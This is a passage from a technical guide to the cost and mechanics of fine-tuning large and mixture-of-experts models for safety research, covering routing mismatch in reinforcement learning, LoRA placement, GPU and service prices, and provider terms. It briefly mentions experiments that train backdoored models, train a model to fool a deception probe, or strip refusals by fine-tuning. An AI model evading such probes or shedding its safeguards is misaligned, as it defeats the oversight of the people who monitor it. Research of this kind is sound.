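which gives 85 for a 4,096-token example on Kimi K2. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so an expert needs roughly 300 tokens at once to keep the chip busy. With 85, the expert multiplications run at less than a third of peak speed. Expert parallelism helps by pooling tokens from several GPUs. With eight GPUs processing 4,096 tokens each, the average rises to 683.

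If each GPU already has plenty of tokens, expert parallelism only adds communication. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106B MoE model with 12B active parameters, trained by the company Prime Intellect. Expert parallelism slowed training, so the team turned it off. In their test of the expert multiplications on an H200, 32,768 tokens were enough to keep the GPU near full speed with up to 128 experts.

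The averages also hide uneven load. Senghaas and colleagues track it with

$$\text{MaxViolation} = \frac{\text{largest load} - \text{average load}}{\text{average load}}$$

A value of 1 means that the busiest expert receives twice the average number of tokens. If experts are on different GPUs, the other GPUs may have to wait for the one with the busiest expert. Narrow fine-tuning data, such as thousands of similar coding examples, will probably use the experts less evenly than varied pretraining text did. A speed test should therefore use the actual fine-tuning data.

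### Where to put the adapters

LoRA on an MoE model can cover only the attention matrices, all the layers that every token uses, or those layers and the experts. In the table, each adapter has rank 32 unless stated otherwise, and memory includes 16 bytes per trained parameter.

| Placement | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 27M parameters, 0.4 GB | 122M, 2 GB |
| Attention and shared experts | no shared experts | 175M, 2.8 GB |
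| Attention and all experts, rank 4 on each routed expert | 234M, 3.8 GB | 2.7B, 44 GB |
| Attention and all experts, rank 32 throughout | 1.7B, 27 GB | 20.6B, 329 GB |

Putting adapters on every expert can make a run too large for one GPU. Qwen3-30B-A3B's frozen weights take 61 GB. Adding rank-32 adapters to every expert brings the total to 88 GB, which does not fit on an H100, while rank-4 adapters bring it to 65 GB. FriendliAI ran rank-8 expert adapters on a single H100, but only for ten steps to test its software.

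Thinking Machines tested the scheme in the third row of the table on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Each expert has its own adapter, whose rank is the chosen total divided by the number of active experts. With eight active experts, a total rank of 32 gives each expert's adapter a rank of 4. This was meant to keep the ratio of adapter size to original weights the same for the experts as for the rest of the model. By parameter count, the ratios match only roughly. At a total rank of 32, the adapter on an expert's matrix is 0.7% as large as that matrix, while the adapter on the attention query matrix is 2.3% as large as the query matrix.

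In this test, attention-only adapters learned much less well than adapters on the experts, and adding attention adapters to the expert ones did not help further. If attention-only LoRA fails to train a behaviour into an MoE model, the adapter placement may be the reason.

Sharing adapter weights between experts saves memory. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a set-up in which each expert has its own version of one LoRA matrix, and all 896 experts in a layer share the other. This cuts the expert adapters at rank 32 from about 53 billion parameters to 24 billion. In Jiang's design for Kimi K2, all the experts of a layer that sit on the same GPU share one adapter, which saves more memory but limits how independently the experts can change.

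Training the routers takes little extra memory. Kimi K2's routers, for example, have only about 165 million parameters in total. The main risk is that training them can concentrate tokens on a few experts. Freezing the routers is a simpler starting point, but the routing can still change because adapters in earlier layers alter the routers' input.

### Why reinforcement learning can collapse

Routing widens the mismatch between the probabilities that the generating and training software calculate for the same answer. In an example from Jiang, the generator scores two experts at 0.501 and 0.499 and picks the first, while the training software scores them at 0.498 and 0.502 and picks the second. This rounding difference sends the token through a different expert, which may change its probability a lot. The ratio of the two probabilities then no longer measures how much training has changed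 the policy.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the inference and training software choose different experts for the same token. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 20 million tokens, and processed them again in the training software with the same weights. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the training and inference software were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

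Routing also changes when the weights do. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) found that about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after each update of a 48-layer Qwen3 model. Either cause of routing changes can make the update noisy enough for the model to collapse, and the paper reports that returning to an earlier checkpoint often does not rescue the run.

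### GSPO

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, proposed GSPO (group sequence policy optimization). GRPO calculates a separate probability ratio for each token, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where π_old is the policy before the update and |y_i| the answer's length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 10,000-token answer has a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s_i is 1.0001. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) uses the same averaging effect to explain why GSPO stays stable when 10% of tokens switch experts.

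GSPO limits the ratio to within 0.03 or 0.04% of 1, whereas the GRPO runs in the comparison allowed 20 to 27%. GSPO therefore excluded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster with the same compute. Unlike GSPO, GRPO also needed an extra method to keep the routes fixed.

The averaging may not be the main reason GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a GSPO-style run on Qwen3-30B-A3B that did not use the ratio as a weight and kept only the rule that excludes answers with extreme ratios. Its learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the weighted version. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that GSPO's single ratio does not show which tokens changed, and that tight limits can slow learning.

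### Replaying the recorded routes

Ma and colleagues address the routing mismatch with rollout routing replay (R3), which records which experts the generator used for each token and makes the training software use the same ones. The training software still calculates how much weight to give each expert from its own router scores, so the router can learn. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 halved the KL divergence between the generator and the training software to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level.

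They then trained a fine-tuned version of the model on mathematics problems for up to 180 steps. The table shows the best average score on four benchmarks. TIS, another correction, multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, capped at 2.

| Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | step 120 |
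| 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | none |
| 8 | GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | none |
| 8 | GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | none |
| 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | step 60 |
| 1 | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | step 105 |
| 1 | GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | none |

Each row comes from a single run, and Ma and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks, so gaps of one or two points mean little. The evidence on collapse is stronger, because plain GRPO also collapsed on the base model, a coding-agent task and a smaller DeepSeek model, and R3 prevented it each time. On the base model, TIS also prevented collapse.

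R3 reduced training speed by 3.45%. Its records of expert numbers also use some CPU memory. At 2 bytes per number, Kimi K2 would need 960 bytes per token, or about 8 GB for a step with 512 answers of 16,000 tokens each.

An older version of replay, which SWIFT's training-library guide *Router Replay (R2/R3)* calls R2, records the routes when the training software first processes the answers. Reusing those routes prevents weight updates from changing the routing, but it doesn't remove routing differences between the training software and the software that generated the answers. R2 therefore has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

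Jiang (2026) describes two bugs that can make training replay the wrong expert choices without an error message. In the first, vLLM, which generated the answers, numbered all layers, while the training software counted only the MoE layers, so the records went to the wrong layers. The second occurs because some generation software copies busy experts to several GPUs and records the copy's number instead of the original expert's. In both cases, training used completely different experts from those that generated the answer. Researchers should check that the expert numbers in both programs agree before the first update.

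Mind Lab's training system, MinT, leaves a token out of the update if its recorded route is missing (*MinT*, 2026). Some newer models also choose which earlier tokens to attend to, and MinT cannot yet replay all of those choices. It instead drops tokens whose probability ratio is too far from 1.

GSPO is still in use. For example, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it to train agents for peer review. GSPO is easier to try than R3 because it changes only the loss. R3 is the better choice when the software supports it, especially with one update per batch. With only one update, GSPO's ratio is always 1 if the training software computes both probabilities in it, so GSPO corrects nothing.

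A safety experiment that compares a dense model with an MoE model needs one of these remedies, because otherwise the MoE model may collapse during training while the dense model trains normally.

### Models released in 4-bit or 8-bit formats

Developers often release large MoE models with the experts stored at 4 or 8 bits. In MXFP4, the format of gpt-oss and Kimi K3, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so a weight takes 4.25 bits on average. Training cannot update these weights directly, because rounding would erase most of the changes.

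For full fine-tuning, the software first converts the weights to 16 bits, which removes the memory advantage. LoRA can use the released weights as they are. This works like QLoRA, but without a new rounding step, because the developer has already chosen the 4-bit values. For the reference model with the third row's adapters and the usual margin, LoRA needs three eight-GPU H200 nodes at 16 bits, two at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. One node costs about $48 an hour.

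A software bug can cancel the memory saving from 4-bit weights without being obvious. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes a "secretly-8-bit" bug in which NVIDIA's 4-bit software kept a transposed copy of each weight. That would double the memory needed for the weights, and the model would no longer fit on a single node.

In reinforcement learning, the generator can run the model at 4 bits while the trainer uses 16 bits. Feng and Bertoncini run the 4-bit Kimi K3 generator on two B300 nodes instead of the four it would need at 16 bits. They found about the same mismatch between generator and trainer at either precision, possibly because only 47% of K3's active parameters are stored at 4 bits. The share is about 97% for recent GLM models, so the result may not apply to them.

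They also found a fault that silently corrupted their rollouts. The generator combined two sets of weights when it loaded the model and kept using the old combined weights after each update. LMSYS guards against such problems by scoring one fixed answer in both programs at every step. If training changes the answer's probability in only one program, the new weights have not taken effect in the other.

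### Hardware used in published runs

Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air-Base with full fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s. The model's training state needs only about 1.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, so most of the GPUs were there for speed. At Together AI's price, 512 H200s cost about $74,000 a day. With the model sharded over 32 GPUs, the team could fit sequences of up to 48,000 tokens. Moving activations to CPU memory raised the limit to 72,000 with almost no loss of speed. Splitting each sequence across GPUs allowed 256,000 tokens but reduced accuracy, so the team did not use it.

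LoRA needs far fewer GPUs, even for models ten times as large. According to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, Mind Lab used 64 H800s in December 2025 for reinforcement learning with LoRA on Kimi K2. At the H100 price, those GPUs would cost $255 an hour. Mind Lab reportedly nearly matched the results of full training with about 10% of the resources. Its 64 GPUs are 22% of the 288 in Jiang's count, so the 10% must come from a different comparison.

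LMSYS describes a Kimi K3 run that used rank-32 LoRA on 64 GB300s for 12 hours. The generator and trainer took turns on the same GPUs because they needed 225 and 155 GiB per GPU, which together exceed the 277 GiB each GPU had. The model went from 13 to 23 correct answers on 30 competition problems. Answers over 4,096 tokens counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from learning to give shorter answers.

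The Kimi K3 run would cost about $8,800 at Together AI's B300 price. It generated at most 16 million tokens in 60 steps, or about 20,000 per GPU-hour, while the 8B run by Khatri and colleagues generated 3.7 million per GPU-hour. Kimi K3 has 13 times as many active parameters as the 8B model, which explains only a small part of the gap. Each step had just 64 answers, one per GPU, and the run also included evaluations. The run shows that training works on this hardware, but a real experiment should use larger batches.

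Several runs can also share one frozen model, which MinT keeps in GPU memory while swapping the adapters and their optimizer states. On a 30B MoE model, training several policies this way was 1.45 times as fast as training them one after another, with no increase in peak memory. This suits a safety experiment in which the harmful arm and the control start from the same model.

*Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, from xyzlabs, describes an even smaller set-up. The research group SphereLab says its software runs reinforcement learning on trillion-parameter models with eight B200s, which would cost $74 an hour. A 4-bit model of that size fits in the GPUs' memory, but the claim needs an independent test.

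Small MoE models are much easier to start with. Unsloth, which develops fine-tuning software, reports that fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b takes 12.8 GB of GPU memory. That fits on a 24 GB gaming card, but only with the weights at about 4 bits, since they take 42 GB at 16 bits. For 16-bit LoRA on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Unsloth reports 63 GB. The larger gpt-oss-120b takes about 62 GB at 4 bits, which leaves little room on an H100, so a second GPU or an H200 is safer.

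## Renting GPUs or using a managed training service

A researcher who doesn't want to set up GPUs can pay a company to run the training. The best-known service for this kind of research is Tinker, from Thinking Machines, which also published *LoRA Without Regret*. The researcher runs a Python program on an ordinary computer, and the program sends instructions to Tinker's GPUs.

### How Tinker works

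Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the four Tinker functions that a researcher's program calls. `sample` generates text, `forward_backward` runs a batch through the model and computes the gradients, `optim_step` updates the weights, and `save_state` stores the training state. Supervised fine-tuning repeats `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. In reinforcement learning, the program first calls `sample` and scores the answers with the researcher's own grader. The researcher controls the data, the loss and the rewards, while Tinker handles the GPUs and recovers from hardware failures.

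Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. An adapter for an 8B model takes 168 MB at rank 32, Tinker's default, so one frozen copy of the base model can serve many customers at once. This lets Tinker charge by the token, so customers pay nothing while they fix a bug or wait for a grader.

On 13 November 2026, Thinking Machines' prices for Qwen3-8B per million tokens were $0.195 for prompt tokens, $0.60 for generated tokens and $0.44 for training tokens. Cached prompt tokens cost a fifth of the normal prompt price. Prices for MoE models depend on the number of active parameters.

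### What other services allow

For Together AI's ordinary fine-tuning jobs, the customer uploads a dataset and chooses supervised training or DPO. *Together Post-Training* describes the company's newer service, which works like Tinker and accepts programs written for Tinker, but charges by the GPU-minute. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* describes a similar service, still in preview.

| Service | Training method | Custom losses | Reinforcement learning |
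|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | LoRA | Yes | Yes |
| Together AI fine-tuning jobs | LoRA, or full for some models | No | No |
| Together Post-Training | LoRA, or full for some models | Yes | Yes |
| Fireworks Training API | LoRA or full | Yes | Yes |

Fireworks offers full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on 64 B200s. Those GPUs have about 11.5 TB of memory, but the usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter comes to 16 TB, so Fireworks must store some of the training state in fewer bytes or outside the GPUs. A researcher would need to know which before comparing the results with another full fine-tuning run.

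The cloud company Crusoe offers a simpler LoRA service with preset settings. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*, a job can end automatically when the model stops improving. This saves money, but the harmful and control arms of an experiment might stop after different amounts of training. Running both arms for the same fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

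### Reinforcement learning at Tinker's prices

The standard run from the section on reasoning outputs has 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At 2,000 tokens per answer, Tinker charges $384 to generate the answers and $282 to train on them. The table compares the totals with the earlier estimates for rented GPUs.

| Average answer | Tinker | Rented H100s, estimated | Rented GB200s, at the measured rate |
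|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $670 | $260 | $1,620 |
| 16,000 tokens | $5,300 | $10,300 | $12,960 |

Short mathematics prompts would add less than $25. A reference model would add more on Tinker, where a forward pass requested through the training client costs as much as a forward and backward pass. Computing the reference probabilities this way would add $282 to the shorter run and about $2,250 to the longer one. The H100 estimates already include the reference model.

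Tinker is relatively cheap for long answers because it charges the same for every generated token, while the cost per token on a rented GPU rises with the length of the answer. For a run with no reference model, Tinker becomes cheaper than rented H100s at about 8,000 tokens per answer if the H100s generate text at a quarter of their maximum speed, and at about 16,000 tokens if they run at half.

### Supervised fine-tuning prices

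Together AI publishes two lists of fine-tuning prices without saying which method each covers. According to its documentation, LoRA and full fine-tuning have different rates. The cheaper list covers 29 models, including Kimi K2.6, while the more expensive one covers only 11, none larger than 70B. The more expensive list is almost certainly for full fine-tuning, which needs far more memory than LoRA.

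The next table gives prices per million training tokens. The last column includes only the cost of the arithmetic for LoRA on H100s at $3.99 an hour, assuming 40% utilization for dense models and 20% for MoE models.

| Model | Tinker | Together AI, LoRA | Together AI, full | Rented H100s, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B | $0.44 | $0.34 | $0.38 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | $4.10 | $1.05 | – | $0.30 |
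| Llama 3.3 70B | – | $2.03 | $2.24 | $0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.74 | $2.50 | – | $0.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4.84 | $15.00 | – | $0.72 |

Tinker costs four times as much as Together AI for the dense 27B model but less than a third as much for the two large MoE models.

Together AI charges $2,030 to train Llama 3.3 70B on a billion tokens with LoRA and $2,240 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning costs only 10% more, even though it takes about 50% more arithmetic and many more GPUs. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to choose LoRA for this model at Together AI.

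The compute for full fine-tuning on a billion tokens costs $1,180 on rented H100s at 40% utilization. Renting costs more than the managed service if average utilization, including idle time, falls below about 21%. The 70B runs described earlier reached 23% and 28%, not counting failed attempts, so a team doing this for the first time would probably save little by renting.

The managed service costs less for short runs. Full fine-tuning of the 70B model on 10 million tokens costs about $22 at Together AI, compared with $44 on 16 H100s that take half an hour to start. Together AI also refunds the whole charge if a job fails, and a customer who cancels pays only for completed steps.

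Turning off packing can make these jobs much more expensive, because Together AI then charges for every example as if it had the maximum length. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, LoRA on the 70B model would cost $665 instead of $20.

For an 8B model, renting is cheaper if the GPU stays busy. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, calculates that LoRA on a rented A100 costs $0.09 per million tokens, the same as the H100 figure in the table. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, but the calculation is easy to check. Huynh puts the break-even point at 40 to 50% sustained GPU use, but the article's prices imply about 23%, since a fully used GPU costs $0.09 per million tokens and Tinker charged $0.40 at the time.

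At Tinker's current price, a rented H100 is cheaper only if it processes more than about 9 million tokens an hour, roughly a fifth of its maximum throughput. A small project can easily average less than that because setup and debugging take up rented time. Training on 10 million tokens costs $4.40 on Tinker and about $2.90 on a rented H100, including half an hour of setup, but one extra hour of debugging on the H100 would make it the more expensive option.

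Together Post-Training charges for GPUs instead of tokens, so the customer pays for idle time, as with rented GPUs. A B200 normally costs $11.00 an hour, or $9.00 under a promotion until 14 December 2026. An ordinary on-demand B200 costs $9.29. Queueing and startup are free, but the GPUs can sit idle for an hour before the service shuts them down, which costs up to $88 for eight GPUs. Several LoRA runs can share the same GPUs at no extra hourly cost, so the service suits experiments with many similar runs.

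### The price of long context

Some models on Tinker have a second version for longer text. For gpt-oss-120b, the price per million training tokens rises from $0.737 with a 32K limit to $2.33 with a 128K limit. Prompt and sampling prices stay the same. The higher price applies to all training tokens in a run that uses the longer version, including those in short examples.

Training on 1,000 agent transcripts of 40,000 tokens each would cost $93 with the 128K version. Cutting each transcript to 32,768 tokens would reduce the cost to $24, but it could remove the behaviour the experiment is meant to study, and saving $69 does not justify that risk.

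The increase varies by model. The 128K version of Kimi K2.6 also costs about 3.2 times as much as the 32K version, while the 256K version of Qwen3.8-27B costs only 1.8 times as much as the 64K version.

### How Tinker's prices have changed

Tinker was free when it launched in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*), and it began charging the following month. According to Huynh, the price of generating a million tokens with Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.60 on 17 July 2026, and the price of training on them rose from $0.40 to $0.44. These increases raised the cost of the standard run with 2,000-token answers from $512 to about $670.

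The company's own price table from November supports this account. Of the ten models in Huynh's list, eight still had exactly the article's post-increase prices. The sampling price for Qwen3.5-9B had since fallen from $1.995 to $0.807, and Thinking Machines Lab confirms it has cut prices as the service has become more efficient. The tenth model was on a temporary discount.

Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), new prices take effect as soon as the company publishes them. The July change raised the cost of the standard run by 30%, so a grant proposal that relies on Tinker should allow for another increase of at least that much.

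### Access to activations and gradients

Many safety methods use a model's activations, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect deception from them. Tinker's four functions are for generating text, training and saving, and the company's description of them includes no way to read activations or gradients.

A researcher can get around this by training on Tinker and analysing the model elsewhere. According to Huynh, customers can export the adapter in a standard format or download a merged model. The researcher can then run an 8B model on one rented H100 and read any activation. Kimi K2.6 at 16 bits would need several servers, so analysing it could cost more than training it. Together Post-Training and Crusoe also let customers download weights.

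Downloading the weights doesn't help when an experiment uses activations during training. Examples include training a model to fool a probe and applying a defence that changes how the model represents dangerous topics. These experiments need rented GPUs unless a managed service explicitly supports losses computed from activations.

Managed services also make it harder to investigate mismatches between the generating and training software. Together AI replays expert choices for some MoE models, much like the R3 method described earlier. Fireworks AI publishes the KL divergence between its generating and training software and considers any value below 0.01 good enough for production. But training can still collapse below that threshold, as GRPO did when Ma and colleagues tested it on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with a divergence of only 0.0015.

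Tinker has a loss called StableReinforce for the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new* describes it as an early version that may change, so it is risky for an experiment that others will need to repeat.

Tinker doesn't offer full fine-tuning, so a team that wants to check whether LoRA is enough for safety findings (discussed in a later section) needs another service or its own GPUs to fully fine-tune the same model.

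### Rules about deliberately flawed models

Tinker's terms of January 2026 have no specific rule about training a model to have a backdoor or to behave badly. They ban any use that Thinking Machines Lab considers "harmful or objectionable" and forbid sending malicious code through the service. Either rule, read broadly, could cover a backdoored model or a dataset of insecure code. The company may review customers' data and suspend an account immediately.

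Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) invites proposals on emergent misalignment, reward hacking and fine-tuning attacks that remove safeguards. This suggests that the company would accept most such experiments, but the invitation doesn't change the terms. Written permission is a sensible precaution before uploading harmful data.

Thinking Machines Lab has separate rules for Inkling, its own family of open-weight models, and they apply even on rented GPUs. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids attempts to remove a model's safeguards. The policy does not make clear whether this covers every attempt or only those meant to produce prohibited content, and it has no exception for research. A team testing how easily fine-tuning removes refusals would need to settle this with the company first or use another model.

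Universities may have their own restrictions. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) warns that the university had no agreement with Tinker or Together AI and had not approved either for Stanford data. Tinker's terms also ban uploading health, financial or other sensitive information. Public datasets and synthetic examples avoid most of these problems.

### Repeating a run

The greatest risk to repeatability is that a service stops offering the model. On 12 June 2026, Tinker retired 19 models, including all its Llama 3 models and most of its Qwen3 models. Thinking Machines had used two of the retired models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, in its own LoRA experiments. Anyone repeating those experiments now has to run them elsewhere.

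Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Deprecations* recommends a replacement for each retired model and advises customers not to depend on any specific model. That makes sense for a commercial product, but a replication needs the same model. Replacements can also be short-lived. The company suggested Qwen3.6-27B as one of two replacements for Llama-3.3-70B, then marked it for retirement on 23 October, about four months later.

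A managed service can also change its hardware and software during a project. In its first year, Thinking Machines Lab moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice without interrupting the service, and it updates the software while runs continue. Such changes can alter results slightly because, as Fireworks AI explains, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different rounded sum. If all the control runs finish before the harmful runs begin, an update in between could affect only the harmful runs. Running both sets at the same time avoids this.

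Stanford RCpedia lists full reproducibility as an advantage of local training. On rented GPUs, researchers can at least keep the same model files and software versions, although rounding differences and asynchronous training can still make two runs differ. On a managed service, researchers can best protect reproducibility by downloading the final adapters, keeping a copy of the base model, and recording the training data in the order it was used.

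Tinker stores up to 100 GB or 100 checkpoints for free. When an organization on the free plan reaches either limit, the session saves one last checkpoint and stops. A run that saves a checkpoint after each of its 200 steps would stop about halfway unless the researcher deletes old checkpoints or pays for storage, which costs $0.10 per GB per month.

### Research grants and free credits

New Tinker users received $150 in credits as of July 2026, according to Huynh. At current prices, that pays for training Qwen3-8B on about 340 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab also offers research grants starting at $5,000 and gives university courses $250 per student, according to its 2025 announcement, *Tinker*. Together AI's *Research credits program request* describes a smaller, invitation-only programme that gives students a few hundred dollars.

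The safety grants of August 2026 provide up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, enough for about 75 standard runs with 2,000-token answers or nine with 16,000-token answers. The credits expire after 12 months, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) exclude payments for university overhead.

Under the same conditions, a researcher must submit a copy of any work that uses the company's materials or mentions the company, and wait for written approval before publishing it. The definition of company materials includes parts of its services, so the rule could cover almost any paper based on Tinker, including one that reports a safety problem in Inkling. The conditions set no deadline for approval. A separate agreement can override them, so a safety group should negotiate the right to publish before it accepts the credits.

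## Judging when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

LoRA's memory savings are of little use if it learns less than full fine-tuning from the same data. A researcher might then report that a model resisted a behaviour when in fact the adapter had failed to learn it. With suitable settings, LoRA can match full fine-tuning on most datasets of the size used in safety experiments, but the two methods can produce different models even when their scores are equal.

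### Early results on code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with a learning-rate sweep for each method. Their instruction datasets contained 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers and 103 million of mathematical ones. They also tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of plain code or mathematical web pages. The table shows the best scores on a programming test for the code runs and on school mathematics for the mathematics runs.

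| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining, and the gap grew with the amount of data. On code, full fine-tuning with 4 billion tokens did about as well as LoRA with 20 billion. LoRA kept up on the instruction datasets, but it needed a high rank for code. After four passes over the code data, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

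On a broader mix of instructions and conversations, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning. The code result also depended on sampling. When Biderman and colleagues raised the temperature and gave the models several attempts at each problem, full fine-tuning stayed ahead of LoRA at rank 256 until the number of attempts reached 64.

### Conditions for matching full fine-tuning

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and swept the learning rate for every condition. Each model was trained for one pass through either Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning traces. The article compares losses instead of benchmark scores because losses are less noisy.

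High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed almost the same curve. Lower ranks followed it at first and then fell behind, with the smallest ranks falling behind soonest. They kept improving but needed more steps to reach the same loss. With a 1B model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, though this difference may be due to chance. Each published curve shows the lowest loss that any of the learning rates reached at each step, so a researcher who has to pick one rate in advance may see a larger gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

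The adapters have to cover the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. On the 8B model, rank-256 adapters on attention alone (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers alone (0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain, as in the MoE test described earlier. Biderman and colleagues also found that attention-only adapters did worse on code. The original LoRA paper adapted only attention matrices, and a comparison that still does so puts LoRA at a disadvantage.

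Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, though both did best with small ones. In Thinking Machines' tests on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the two methods widened as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help. With 32 examples per batch, the gap was small and shrank during training. Thinking Machines suspects that the product BA is harder to optimize than a full matrix. Hugging Face's guide to repeating the experiments gives a rule of fewer than 32 examples per batch, but the original article sets no such limit.

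The remaining two conditions require some arithmetic. The adapter must be large enough for the data, and the learning rate must be about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning.

### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines estimates the information in a dataset from the model's loss, which is usually around 1 bit per token during the first pass. This is an upper limit because it includes all the information needed to memorize the text word for word. They also cite earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after very long training. These two figures give a rough estimate of how much data a LoRA adapter can absorb on Llama-3.1-8B, where each unit of rank adds 2.6 million parameters.

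| Rank | Adapter parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each | Training tokens it could memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million bits | 5 million |
| 32 | 84 million | 168 million bits | 168 million |
| 256 | 671 million | 1.3 billion bits | 1.3 billion |

A rank-32 adapter has 17 times the capacity needed for the example run of 10 million tokens. Twenty billion tokens of code far exceed the capacity of even a rank-256 adapter, which is consistent with the losses in continued pretraining.

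But the estimate fails on Biderman and colleagues' code instructions. At rank 64, their adapters had about 160 million parameters, enough for 320 million bits, and the dataset had only 73 million tokens, yet they scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. An adapter may have room for the data but learn it slowly, and Thinking Machines note that the 2-bit figure doesn't measure the speed of learning. The calculation can therefore show that a rank is too small, but not that it is large enough.

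A high rank is therefore the safer choice for supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't require an extra GPU for small models. At rank 256, the 8B model takes about 27 GB before activations, which still fits easily on one H100. A 70B model takes about 193 GB, or 251 GB with the usual margin, so the run needs four H100s.

### Setting the learning rate

In all of Thinking Machines' experiments, both supervised and with reinforcement learning, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning. They fitted a formula to sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models and got a ratio of 9.8. Biderman and colleagues had also found a tenfold difference. A comparison that gives both methods the same rate therefore uses a suboptimal rate for at least one of them.

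Short runs may need a ratio of about 15, according to preliminary evidence from runs of under roughly 100 steps. Many safety experiments are this short. The matrix B starts at zero, and while it is small, changes to A hardly affect the model. As B grows, the same learning rate has more effect, so LoRA learns slowly at first and then speeds up.

In the standard LoRA formula, the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. BA is the sum of r terms, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. The factor α/r turns this sum into an average, and the expected size of an average doesn't depend on the number of terms. Early in training, the training curves for different ranks were so close that Thinking Machines suspected a bug. Between rank 4 and rank 512, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two.

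The tenfold ratio has no good theoretical explanation. A simple argument predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for the 8B model with α = 32. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, call the rule heuristic and derive how the best learning rate should change with the starting values and the multiplier in front of BA.

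| Starting values | Multiplier | Best learning rate as the rank r grows |
|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | 1/r | Stays the same |
| A random, B zero | 1/√r | Falls in proportion to 1/r^(1/4) |
| A random, B zero | 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/√r |
| B random, A zero | 1 | Stays the same, and matches full fine-tuning |

Chen and colleagues' sweeps on Llama-3.2-1B with Tülu 3 agree with the first, third and fourth rows. The best learning rate was more than ten times lower in the fourth row's set-up than in the first's, so the tenfold rule applies to the standard formula and not to LoRA in general. The derivation is much simplified, since it assumes a single trained adapter and replaces Adam with an optimizer that uses only the signs of the gradients. However, they also report that the rules held in tests on vision, image generation and reinforcement learning.

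The fourth set-up could save money in a comparison, because a researcher can find the learning rate with cheap LoRA runs and then use it for full fine-tuning. For a 70B model, the sweep would need four H100s instead of three connected nodes. It would still be sensible to check the transferred rate with one full fine-tuning run above it and one below.

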